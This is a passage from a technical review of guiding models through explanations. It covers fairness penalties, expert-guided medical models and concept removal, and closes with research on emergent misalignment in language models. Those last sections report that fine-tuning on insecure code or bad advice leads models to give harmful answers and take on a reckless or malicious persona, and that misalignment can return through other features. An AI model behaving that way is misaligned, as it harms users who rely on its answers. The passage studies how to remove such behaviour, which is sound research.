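CDEP reduced wrongful predictions of reoffending for both groups, but it may have done this partly by flagging fewer people. If the groups are the same size and half of each did not reoffend, these false alarms fell by 2.5 points, from 17.3% to 14.8% of all defendants. Accuracy rose by only 1 point, so the share of defendants who reoffended but weren't flagged must have risen by about 1.5 points. Rieger and colleagues don't report this share.

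### Why low attribution is not fairness

The middle row of the COMPAS table is the most informative. The network in that row never receives a defendant's race. Its attribution for race is therefore exactly zero, the best result any penalty on race could achieve, but the gap was still 0.21.

Rieger and colleagues explain that Black and white defendants in the data differ in other ways, such as age. Suppose a network ignores race and flags everyone under 25. If 44% of the Black defendants who do not reoffend are under 25, compared with 23% of the white ones, this rule produces the same two rates as the network with race hidden. A penalty on race would not change the rule, because the rule doesn't use race.

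More generally, a model can show low attribution to a protected attribute and remain unfair.

This is possible because common definitions of fairness concern outcomes. Equalised odds, for example, requires a model to have the same false-positive and false-negative rates for every group. Whether a model meets this standard depends on its predictions and on what happened to the people concerned, which attribution scores don't measure.

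Another definition, individual fairness, is closer to the goal of penalising group names. It requires that the prediction stay the same if only the group changed. Hiding race from the network satisfies this automatically, while a network rewarded for using race may treat two otherwise identical defendants differently. Someone who wants both equal treatment of otherwise identical cases and equal error rates may therefore have to choose between them.

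Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, found a similar conflict in text. They measured individual unfairness by swapping the group in a comment, for example "black" for "white", and recording how much the classifier's probability changed. Adding copies of comments with the groups swapped to the training data of one of their BERT classifiers reduced the average change from 3.2 to 0.5 percentage points. But the gap in false-positive rates between comments about Black and white people grew from 0.5 to 5.9 points, and the gap in false-negative rates grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points.

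### Can explanations detect unfairness?

Wang and colleagues used these measures to test 16 versions of feature attribution on hate-speech detection. The tests covered race, gender and religion in two collections of online comments. The researchers left out comments with slurs. They used BERT, the similar model RoBERTa, and three small language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

For each comment, the researchers compared the largest attribution score on any group term with the individual unfairness of the prediction. For race, the best correlation was 0.66 for BERT, with a method that masks the group term. For Qwen3-4B, one of the language models, it was 0.32, with methods based on the size of the gradient. They conclude that the best explanation methods can effectively identify biased predictions.

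The BERT result is less surprising than it sounds, because masking a group term is similar to swapping it for another. Anyone with a list of group terms could also measure the effect of a swap directly, without an explanation.

An explanation method's faithfulness did not predict how well it detected unfairness. On BERT, attention weights did much worse than DecompX on a standard erasure test of faithfulness, but correlated more strongly with unfairness (0.62 against 0.40). Wang and colleagues point out that faithfulness tests cover every word in a comment, while the unfairness test covers only the group terms.

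Explanations were more useful for finding biased predictions than asking a language model whether bias had influenced them. Qwen3-4B flagged 86 of its own 4,000 predictions as influenced by bias, but those 86 changed less than the rest when the group was swapped. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, judged the same predictions better. The 399 it flagged changed by 4.4 points on average, compared with 2.4 for the others. Flagging the half of the predictions with the largest gradients on group terms separated them much more clearly. That half changed by 5.0 points on average, compared with 0.1 for the other half. Both judges date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

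In a small study, six annotators also judged bias from explanations for 48 comments. Their ratings correlated with individual unfairness at 0.43 when they saw how large an effect masking each word had. The correlation was only 0.12 with the explanation they found easiest to interpret, so an easy-to-read explanation may be a poor guide to unfairness.

### Choosing and training fairer models

Detecting an unfair prediction is easier than identifying the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues ranked models by their average attribution to group terms on held-out comments, then checked the ranking against individual unfairness on the test comments. Measuring individual unfairness on the held-out comments gave a perfect ranking for the language models and often took less computation, and no explanation method consistently did as well. They therefore advise against choosing models by their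 explanations. One likely reason the explanations did less well is that training a model to be fairer can also change how its attribution scores behave, so the same score may mean different things in two models.

Predicting gaps in error rates between groups was harder still. Neither the explanations nor the gaps measured on held-out comments ranked the models better than chance. A small gap on one sample of comments may therefore be a poor predictor of the gap on another.

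Wang and colleagues also trained models with a penalty on attributions to group terms. They chose the penalty weight separately for each measure of fairness, by balancing accuracy against fairness on held-out data. They report that the penalty consistently reduced gaps in false-negative rates, usually with little loss of accuracy. Penalties on attention, or on the input multiplied by its gradient, balanced accuracy and fairness most reliably. For gender, penalising only five pronouns worked almost as well as using a list of 222 words for each gender.

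The results are more mixed for integrated gradients, the method Liu and Avci used. Wang and colleagues tested it on BERT, with race as the group. One version of the penalty reduced the false-negative gap from 8.9 to 2.1 points, and the average effect of swapping the group from 3.6 to 3.0. But the false-positive gap grew from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even in the classifier chosen to keep that gap small. Accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 1 point. The false-positive gap matters more to a moderator worried about wrongly flagging harmless comments like "I am gay", and by that measure the unguided classifier was fairer.

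Suppressing attributions could also make later explanations useless for finding the bias that remains. Wang and colleagues found that masking and most measures of gradient size could still be used to detect unfair predictions after training, but attention became much less informative, especially in models trained with a penalty on attention.

Explanations can be better for some groups than for others. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, studied this in HateXplain, a collection of posts in which annotators marked the hateful words. They compared how well attributions matched these human rationales, a property called plausibility, across the groups that the posts concerned. Making the predictions fairer did not by itself close the gaps in plausibility. A version of RoBERTa with adversarial training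 substantially reduced the gaps and improved classification, but strengthening the adversarial part of the training lowered F1 somewhat. If such gaps remain, a moderator who checks decisions by reading the highlighted words could get less helpful explanations for posts about some groups, even when the classifier's error rates are equal across groups.

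## Medical models that favour what experts expect

Clinicians can often name the main risk factors for a disease, but nobody could list every irrelevant column in a hospital's records. Medical researchers have therefore trained models to favour the features that experts endorse, rather than penalising the use of irrelevant ones. HINT did this with regions of photographs. In medicine, the guidance may be a list of risk factors, a network of related genes, an outline on a scan or a record of where radiologists look.

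### Two variables with the same information

*Learning Credible Models* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2017) deals with linear models. Many variables in hospital records are correlated, and ordinary training may keep an unfamiliar one and drop the one in the medical literature. The paper calls a model credible if it relies more on the known variable in such cases and still predicts about as well as other models.

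Their penalty, called expert yielded estimates (EYE), is

$$\text{eye}(\theta) = \lVert (1-r)\odot\theta\rVert_1 + \sqrt{\lVert (1-r)\odot\theta\rVert_1^2 + \lVert r\odot\theta\rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, and $r_i$ is 1 if experts consider feature $i$ a known risk factor and 0 otherwise. The first norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights on the unknown features, and the last is the square root of the sum of the squared weights on the known features. With one known feature of weight $a$ and one unknown feature of weight $b$, the penalty is $|b| + \sqrt{b^2 + a^2}$.

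As an invented example, suppose that every patient taking antibiotics, a known risk factor for some gut infections, is on one particular ward, and that nobody else is. The two variables are then identical in the records, so only the sum $a + b$ affects the predictions. If the data favour a sum of 5, three ways of dividing it give these penalties:

| Weight on antibiotics, weight on ward | Absolute weights (LASSO) | Squared weights | EYE |
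|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 2.5, 2.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 6.04 |
| 0, 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 |

LASSO, a standard penalty that leaves many weights at zero, does not favour any split here. Penalising squared weights, as weight decay does, favours an even split. EYE puts all the weight on antibiotics. The weights still sum to 5, so every prediction stays the same.

A simpler penalty, $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2 + |b|$, has the same effect only when the weights are small, because squares grow faster than absolute values. When the weights sum to 5, the penalty is lowest with 1 on antibiotics and 4 on the ward, the opposite of what the clinician wanted. Doubling every weight doubles the EYE penalty, so the division that minimises it doesn't depend on how large the weights are. If several known factors carry the same information, EYE divides the weight evenly among them.

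Wang and colleagues kept the preference mild to limit the harm from mistaken experts. Moving a tenth of the weight from antibiotics to the ward raises the penalty only from 5 to 5.03, so the model can still use the ward if doing so predicts infections slightly better.

### Infections and deaths in hospital

Their main test was to predict which patients would catch *Clostridium difficile*, a serious infection that often spreads in hospitals. The records covered 143,602 adult stays at a large US hospital, and about 1% of the patients became infected. Specialists identified 264 of the 4,739 variables as known risk factors. The researchers trained the models on the first five years of data and tested them on the most recent year.

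A second test used public data on 4,000 intensive-care patients to predict who would die in hospital. Of the 130 variables, the known factors were age and the 15 measurements in an existing severity score.

"Agreement" in the table is average precision, which is 1 if all the known factors have larger weights than all the others. A random ordering would give about 0.06 for infections and 0.12 for intensive care.

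| Training | Infections: agreement | Infections: AUC | Intensive care: agreement | Intensive care: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EYE | 0.204 | 0.753 | 0.671 | 0.815 |
| LASSO | 0.032 | 0.760 | 0.131 | 0.823 |
| LASSO, unknown factors penalised more | 0.033 | 0.764 | 0.300 | 0.810 |
| Known factors only | 1 | 0.598 | 1 | 0.754 |
| EYE, shuffled list of known factors | 0.031 | 0.748 | 0.589 | 0.792 |

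EYE raised agreement to about six times that of the next-best method on infections (the researchers call this an order of magnitude) and to more than twice that of the next-best on intensive care. It lowered AUC only slightly. The best linear model for infections, which is not in the table, reached an AUC of 0.768. EYE also left roughly 95 weights that weren't close to zero, compared with about 680 for LASSO, so there were fewer to read.

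In a linear model the weights are the explanation, so EYE changed what the model relied on. It is less clear whether the change is an improvement. Known risk factors may be more dependable than a ward number when a hospital reorganises its wards, but the infection test was on later patients from the same hospital, so it provides little evidence of this. The model restricted to known factors was far worse at predicting infections, so the experts' list left out a lot of useful information.

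### Genes that work together

Because no single weight in a neural network belongs to one feature, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, put the expert's knowledge into what they call an attribution prior, a penalty on the features' attribution scores. Their penalties describe how the scores should relate to one another, so nobody has to decide what score each feature should get.

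They also introduced an attribution method, expected gradients, that is fast enough to use in training. Integrated gradients need an uninformative input to start from, and choosing one is awkward. If it is a black image, black pixels always score zero, even when they matter. Expected gradients use other training examples as starting points and average over them:

$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

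The method draws a training example $x'$ and a random point on the line between $x'$ and $x$, takes the gradient there, and multiplies it by the difference between the two inputs. In the bird classifier with the photographer's signature, if the starting photograph is unsigned, the signature scores 12 when the point falls in the first half of the line and 0 when it falls in the second, for an average of 6, as with integrated gradients. If the starting photograph is signed, the score is always 0 because both photographs have the signature. If half the training photographs are signed, the signature's final score is 3.

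The advantage of expected gradients over integrated gradients is mostly speed. Integrated gradients usually need 20 to 300 gradient calculations per example. With expected gradients, one random draw per example was enough during training, because the errors average out over thousands of steps. On a synthetic benchmark, removing the features that each method ranked as most positive changed the model's output by 3.61 for expected gradients, 3.54 for integrated gradients and 0.04 for input gradients.

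Expected gradients did badly on the coloured digits that Rieger and colleagues used to test CDEP. In the 2021 version of their paper, Erion and colleagues explained such results by saying that the two methods suit different tasks. CDEP scores a group of features chosen in advance, while their own penalties need a score for every feature.

For genes, the penalty is

$$\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,(\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j)^2$$

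where $\bar\phi_i$ is the average size of gene $i$'s attribution over all the examples, and $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between genes $i$ and $j$ in a published network of gene interactions. If two strongly linked genes have importances of 0.8 and 0.2, the squared gap is 0.36, and it falls to zero when both are 0.5. The penalty has no effect on genes without links. It also ignores the direction of a gene's effect, so one linked gene may raise the prediction while the other lowers it.

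The team used this penalty to predict how well drugs kill cancer cells from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The data covered 30,816 combinations of 218 patients and 145 drugs. No patient appeared in both the training and the test data, so the network was tested only on new patients. They first trained the network normally, then added five passes through the data that alternated between the usual loss and the gene penalty.

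Over ten retrainings, the guided network explained significantly more of the variation in drug response than the unguided one (p = 0.002). The gain was small, as the chart of results runs only from 0.34 to 0.40, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

They also ran the kind of control that HINT had failed, moving the links to random pairs of genes while keeping the same number of links. The network then did no better than the unguided one (p = 0.23). Neither shrinking all the attributions equally nor applying the gene penalty to input gradients helped significantly. The improvement therefore seems to need both real biological links and a good attribution method.

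The guided network also gave more importance to genes already associated with leukaemia. This is weaker evidence, because the penalty spreads importance among related genes whether or not the predictions improve.

Another experiment used an even vaguer attribution prior, which assumed only that a few measurements should account for most of the importance. Networks trained with this prior on data from just 100 patients predicted ten-year survival better than networks trained with other penalties. The researchers repeated the comparison on 200 random samples.

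### Chest X-rays and misplaced attention

An expert can mark the region of a scan that matters. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) expected training a network to use this region to improve both its heat maps and its accuracy on shifted data, but the two often changed independently.

They built two tasks from public chest X-rays, each with a shortcut. In the first, the network had to recognise an enlarged heart, and the shortcut was which collection the image came from. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one collection and 10% from another, and the test data reversed these shares. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, because earlier networks had used the shoulders to identify the hospital. In the second task, the network had to recognise pneumonia, and the shortcut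 was whether the X-ray beam had entered the patient from the front or the back. Boxes marked the affected parts of the lungs.

The researchers compared Ross's gradient penalty with four other methods:

- **GradMask** also penalises gradients outside the mask, but uses the difference between the two classes' scores.
- **Masked training** shows the network only images in which the pixels outside the mask are shuffled.
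- **ActDiff** shows it both the original and the shuffled image, and penalises differences between the internal features they produce.
- **The adversarial method** has the same aim as ActDiff, but trains a second network to tell the two sets of features apart while the first learns to prevent this.

"Shifted" in the table is the AUC when the shortcut reverses in the test data. "Overlap" is the area shared by the mask and the pixels that integrated gradients rank as most important on the shifted data, divided by their combined area. "No shortcut" is the AUC with the correlation removed from both the training and the test data.

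| Training | Heart: shifted | Heart: overlap | Heart: no shortcut | Pneumonia: shifted | Pneumonia: overlap | Pneumonia: no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
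| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

ActDiff shows the mismatch between AUC and heat-map overlap most clearly. On shifted pneumonia images, it raised AUC from 0.20, far below chance, to 0.68, but its heat maps overlapped less with the affected areas than the unguided network's did. On the heart task without a shortcut, GradMask improved the overlap from 0.42 to 0.48 while AUC hardly changed. ActDiff's overlap on shifted pneumonia images was also lower than the unguided network's when measured with occlusion, so the mismatch isn't specific to gradients.

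Viviano and colleagues suggest that the shortcut may not be confined to one part of the image. An X-ray taken from the other side looks different everywhere, including inside the lungs, so a network can use the difference even if it relies only on pixels inside the mask. In their artificial images, where the shortcut was a box in one corner, better heat maps did go with better accuracy.

The researchers conclude that guidance helps when the data shift and hurts when they don't, but the harm depends on the method. Without a shortcut in the data, GradMask and the gradient penalty barely reduced performance, while masked training and ActDiff reduced it a lot on at least one task. The gains may also be overstated, because the researchers chose their settings on validation data with the same reversed shortcut as the test data. Unguided networks trained on data without the shortcut reached 0.93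 and 0.76, though their test data also lacked it. A hospital that can collect balanced data should therefore probably do that first.

### Where radiologists look

Drawing outlines takes up radiologists' time, but an eye tracker can record where they look during their normal work. In *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026), researchers used such recordings to guide a system called CoGaze. They pretrained it on chest X-rays together with text, so that it learned general features before being applied to a particular task.

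CoGaze treats gaze as a probability map over the image. Its loss uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. An earlier approach turned the gaze into a yes-or-no mask. If a radiologist spends 60% of the time on one region, 30% on a second and 10% on a third, a mask marks all three equally. The mask therefore cannot be used to distinguish a model that divides its attention in the same way from one with the 60% and the 10% swapped.

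The researchers trained a version of CoGaze with masks and found that the probability map gave better results on every task they compared, including classifying images without task-specific training, matching images with text and writing reports. The divergence also worked better than squared error or a measure of overlap. They treat faint gaze signals as noise and use a threshold to suppress them.

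This is reasonable evidence that the time radiologists spend looking at each region is useful information. It doesn't settle whether the model relies on the same evidence as the radiologist, because better features could improve all of these tasks even if it doesn't. A version trained with gaze recorded on another patient's image would be a useful control, like the false cues in visual question answering. Gaze is also an imperfect sign of importance, since a radiologist may look longest at something confusing and then dismiss it.

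### A target calculated from physics

In some fields, the target explanation can be calculated. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained networks to find the tip of a growing crack in aluminium-alloy sheets. The input was a map of how far each point on the surface had moved under load. An unguided network tended to use the path of the crack, where these measurements are noisy.

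The stress around a crack tip follows a known formula, the Williams series. The researchers fitted its coefficients to the measured movements and calculated the stress at each point. They then trained the network's Grad-CAM++ maps (a variant of Grad-CAM) to match the areas of high stress. One version of the target used only ones and zeros, and the other used values that faded gradually. As a control, the researchers also used two misleading targets that directed the network towards corners of the image. All the guided networks first trained for 30 passes without guidance, because an untrained network has no meaningful explanation to correct.

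The table gives averages over ten networks for each target. The first column is the loss on labelled data, where 0 means perfect overlap with the true crack tip. The second column is the share of images from a different experiment in which the network marked exactly one connected region. The last column gives the results of a deletion test before and after guidance, where lower values mean more faithful explanations.

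| Target | Loss | One region marked | Deletion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stress, yes or no | 0.67 | 94% | 0.51 → 0.36 |
| High stress, gradual | 0.67 | 67% | 0.47 → 0.31 |
| Misleading, yes or no | 0.70 | 78% | 0.47 → 0.59 |
| Misleading, gradual | 0.72 | 85% | 0.52 → 0.55 |
| None | 0.72 | 86% | 0.60 → 0.60 |

The physical targets gave a significantly lower loss than the misleading ones, so the content of the guidance mattered. They also made the explanations more faithful, though an explanation can match a target without being faithful.

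In the other experiment, Talies and colleagues describe physically guided networks as markedly more robust, but this holds only for the yes-or-no target. Guidance with the gradual target did worse than no guidance, and its results varied widely between networks. The 94% counts a single region as a success even if it is in the wrong place, so it isn't an accuracy. The researchers could not check the position because these images had no labels.

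The formula removes opinion from the stress values, but other parts of the target still depend on it. The decision to direct the network towards high stress came partly from discussions with specialists in fracture mechanics. Physics also doesn't determine whether the target should be yes-or-no or gradual, and this choice made a difference of 27 points. The yes-or-no version worked better for cracks, while the gradual version worked better for radiologists' gaze.

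### When experts are wrong or disagree

Wang and colleagues' experiments with shuffled lists show how the EYE penalty performs when the expert knowledge it is given is wrong. They seem to have measured agreement between each of these models and the shuffled list it received, judging by how they interpret the scores. For infections, agreement was only 0.031, so the false list had little effect on the model, and AUC fell by just 0.005. For intensive care, agreement was 0.589, almost as high as with the real list, and AUC fell from 0.815 to 0.792. Wang and colleagues suspect that so many of the intensive-care variables are correlated that even randomly chosen ones predict death fairly well.

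The intensive-care result is a warning that doctors may see familiar risk factors at the top of a model's list and take this as confirmation from the data, when the penalty put them there. In the example of the antibiotics and the ward, the infection might come from a contaminated sink on the ward. Nobody could detect the mistake from the records, and the model would be just as accurate, but the hospital might restrict antibiotics and leave the sink untreated.

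Wang and colleagues also simulated mistaken experts, and EYE did as well as other penalties, with an AUC of about 0.90. But the simulated experts could only be wrong about whether a whole group of correlated variables mattered, and they always chose the right variables within each group. The simulation therefore leaves out the mistake in the antibiotics example, the kind that the data are least able to correct.

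Gao and colleagues warn that a roughly outlined mask may cut off part of an object. Dembinsky and colleagues note that even an accurate mask need not cover the evidence that a network uses.

Experts may also disagree, and the right way to combine their marks depends on the penalty. Suppose one radiologist outlines a tumour and another also includes a swollen lymph node. If the penalty applies to everything outside the mask, using the smaller outline discourages the model from using the node, so it is safer to keep everything either radiologist marked. A probability map can instead give the node half the weight of the tumour.

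The EYE penalty allows something similar, because $r$ can take values between 0 and 1. Suppose $r$ is the share of experts who list a variable, and two variables carry identical information. If all the experts list the first and none list the second, the first gets all the weight. If half of them also list the second, the formula gives the second about 46% of the weight, so it would look nearly as important as the first despite having half the votes.

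## Removing concepts inside a model

Clinicians can correct a model of hospital records fairly easily because every column has a name. Image models are harder to correct because pixels have no names, and nobody can draw a mask for "ignore colour", as the coloured digits showed. Text poses a similar problem when the unwanted feature, such as the writer's tone, runs through the whole passage. Researchers have therefore tried to correct models using concepts, either by making a model describe its input in named concepts or by looking for concepts in its internal activations.

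### A rule about grey cubes

*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) introduced CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes in three classes. Scenes in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is grey in every training image but has a random colour in the test images. The second class has a similar shortcut involving the material of a small sphere, and the third has none.

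Their model first turns each scene into a table, with one row per object and entries for its shape, size, material, colour and position. The researchers had already trained this part on labelled scenes. A second part predicts the class from the table alone, and integrated gradients score each entry. An explanation can therefore show that the model used a cube's grey colour, and a user can reject that entry while keeping the cube's shape and size.

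The researchers simulated the user by supplying the true class rules, and penalised the squared difference between these and the model's scores. For comparison, they guided an ordinary convolutional network with outlines of the relevant objects. They also ran both tests on CLEVR-Hans7, which has seven classes and more complicated rules. The table gives accuracy on test images without the shortcuts, in per cent:

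| Model and feedback | CLEVR-Hans3, before | After | CLEVR-Hans7, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, outlines | 70.3 | 70.8 | 84.5 | 89.3 |
| Table of concepts, class rules | 81.7 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 95.0 |

On CLEVR-Hans3, the outlines moved the heat maps onto the right objects but hardly changed accuracy. On CLEVR-Hans7, they helped slightly more than the class rules did, so outlines can be useful in scenes with several objects. The table of concepts raised accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 by 11 points before anyone made any corrections.

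Supplying the complete class rule comes close to telling the model the answer. The researchers also tried a single rule that a real user could easily give, "never use grey", and applied it to every image. Accuracy on the first class, where grey was the shortcut, rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. If the overall figure is the average of the three classes, accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%.

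### Finding concepts in a language model

Most language models don't produce a table of concepts. Each layer represents a word as a long list of numbers, its activations, and a single number in the list rarely has one clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

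Here $x$ is the list of activations, $v_i$ is the direction of dictionary entry $i$ (a "feature"), and $f_i$ is how active that feature is. The constant $b$ is the same for every word, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of $x$ that the dictionary doesn't reproduce. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises total activity, so most $f_i$ are zero for any given word. A person can try to work out what a feature means by reading the texts in which it is most active.

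In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features to remove a shortcut from a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

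Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each internal feature affects the classifier's accuracy, and keep the influential ones. There were 67.
2. Have a person judge whether each feature is relevant to the task, by looking at the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.
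3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data.

The first step uses a version of integrated gradients, so feature attribution still determines which features the person sees. But the third step changes the model's calculation directly.

In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession. Concept bottleneck probing classifies each text by its similarity to a list of named concepts. Two other comparisons used the labels of the balanced data to choose the 55 features, or 55 single neurons, that most influenced gender accuracy.

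| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Features chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Neurons chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

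SHIFT with retraining nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, although it used no labels that distinguished profession from gender. The person using it also didn't need to know in advance that gender was the problem. The success of retraining is more surprising, because gender still predicted the labels in the retraining data. With the gender features switched off, the classifier apparently had little left to learn gender from.

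Choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them with labels. Because the researchers removed most of the influential features, a useful extra control would be to switch off 55 of the 67 at random. *GKnow* (2026) also warns that setting activations to zero can put a model in a state it never encountered in training. Zero is a normal value for a single sparse feature, but 55 zeros at once may be an unusual combination. Retraining may help partly by adapting the classifier to that combination.

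The experiment has since become a standard way to test sparse autoencoders. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses a benchmark adapted from SHIFT. A high score means that the autoencoder keeps the unwanted concept in separate features, which can be removed with little damage to the rest.

### Learning a task without the concept

Sometimes the disfavoured feature is a tendency that fine-tuning brings out in the model. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as educational material. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shortcut, in which the model learns a malicious persona along with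 the task of writing insecure code because every training example combines the two.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to keep the two apart. It starts with directions in the model's activations that someone has labelled as unwanted. During fine-tuning, it removes those directions from the activations, so the model has to learn the task without them. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives the usual formula for removing one direction:

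$$h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

where $h$ is the list of activations and $\hat v$ is the unwanted direction, scaled to length 1. For example, if $h = (2, 1)$ and $\hat v = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $h\cdot\hat v = 2$ and the result is $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along $\hat v$. The next layer receives no signal in that direction, so fine-tuning cannot lower the loss by making the signal stronger. Later layers could still write the direction back in. *From Behavior to Mechanism*, which applies the formula while a model generates text, therefore removes the same direction at all 80 layers.

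Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compare CAFT's results on insecure code with those of their own method, GRASP. "Misaligned" is the share of misaligned answers among the model's coherent answers to general questions, and "task" is how often the model wrote vulnerable code when asked to complete a program. One version of CAFT finds its directions with principal component analysis, which identifies those along which activations vary most, and the other uses a sparse autoencoder.

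| Training | Misaligned | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, three passes through the data | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The model already wrote vulnerable code 39.9% of the time before fine-tuning. Measured from that baseline, CAFT with principal components kept 83% of what ordinary fine-tuning had taught and removed most of the misalignment. The autoencoder version kept 88% but removed less than half of the misalignment. The CAFT figures appear to be published results rather than new runs, so small differences between them and GRASP's figures mean little.

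GRASP rests on an objection to CAFT. Removing a direction also removes whatever legitimate information the original model kept there, when the aim is only to stop fine-tuning from adding to it. GRASP therefore leaves the activations alone and edits the updates to the weights. It first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the strongest single pattern in the resulting weight changes, $uv^\top$. It then starts again from the original model and subtracts this pattern from every gradient $g$:

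$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^\top\rangle\, uv^\top$$

The model keeps its original reliance on the pattern but cannot easily increase it. The method needs no labels, but it is risky because it assumes that the strongest pattern is the unwanted one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues expect this to hold only when the task is varied and the unwanted feature is unlikely under the original model. They suggest that a person inspect the pattern before removing it.

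They also fine-tuned a small model on financial advice from Reddit, mostly written by right-leaning users. The probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473. Removing an automatically chosen direction from the activations during training, as CAFT does, barely helped (0.459), while GRASP lowered the probability to 0.397. They report that GRASP also led to better financial advice than ordinary fine-tuning, with a quality score of 0.99 against 0.77. However, the original model scored 1.69, so it did better on both measures before any fine-tuning.

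### When the task disappears too

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether removing a persona from a model's activations works better than removing random directions. He gave a 14-billion-parameter model identical answers after two introductions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. From the differences in activations, he obtained a small set of directions for the persona. He then removed these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice.

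Removing the chosen directions reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%, so the choice of directions mattered. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score on that narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. That score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so it isn't independent evidence. Giving reckless advice in one field may be part of having a reckless persona, in which case no intervention could remove the persona without also removing the bad advice.

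Timing also mattered. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports a sharper contrast in another setting. An unwanted behaviour stayed at 88% when the researcher switched off selected features during generation, but fell to 0% when the researcher switched them off during fine-tuning.

Nadaf also subtracted his persona directions from the weight gradients, a method similar to GRASP's, but this had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%). His result is compatible with GRASP's because the directions were different. Nadaf took his from the original model's activations, and their overlap with the weight changes that caused the misalignment was no greater than chance would predict. GRASP takes its pattern from the weight changes themselves.

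Steering activations away from a persona can backfire. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which subtracting a persona direction during fine-tuning, rather than projecting it out, raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Their explanation is that subtraction pushes the activation below zero, and training compensates by pushing it back up.

### A penalty on internal features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, return to a penalty with a weight λ, but apply it to features of a sparse autoencoder instead of attribution scores. They look for features that change when a model becomes misaligned, then keep those that can both cause misalignment when strengthened in the original model and reduce it when reversed in the misaligned one. For features that rise with misalignment, the penalty is

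$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \text{ReLU}\big(z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2\Big]$$

where $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$ in the model during training and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original model. If a feature has an activity of 0.5 in the original, raising it to 0.8 costs 0.09 before weighting, while lowering it to 0.3 costs nothing. The model can therefore go on using the feature as much as it did before. A matching term covers features that fall with misalignment.

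A strong penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad advice and insecure code. Performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%, and the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. This is a much better trade-off than Nadaf's, though the models, tasks and measures differ. But the misalignment came back with prolonged fine-tuning, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had begun to use other features or layers for the same purpose.

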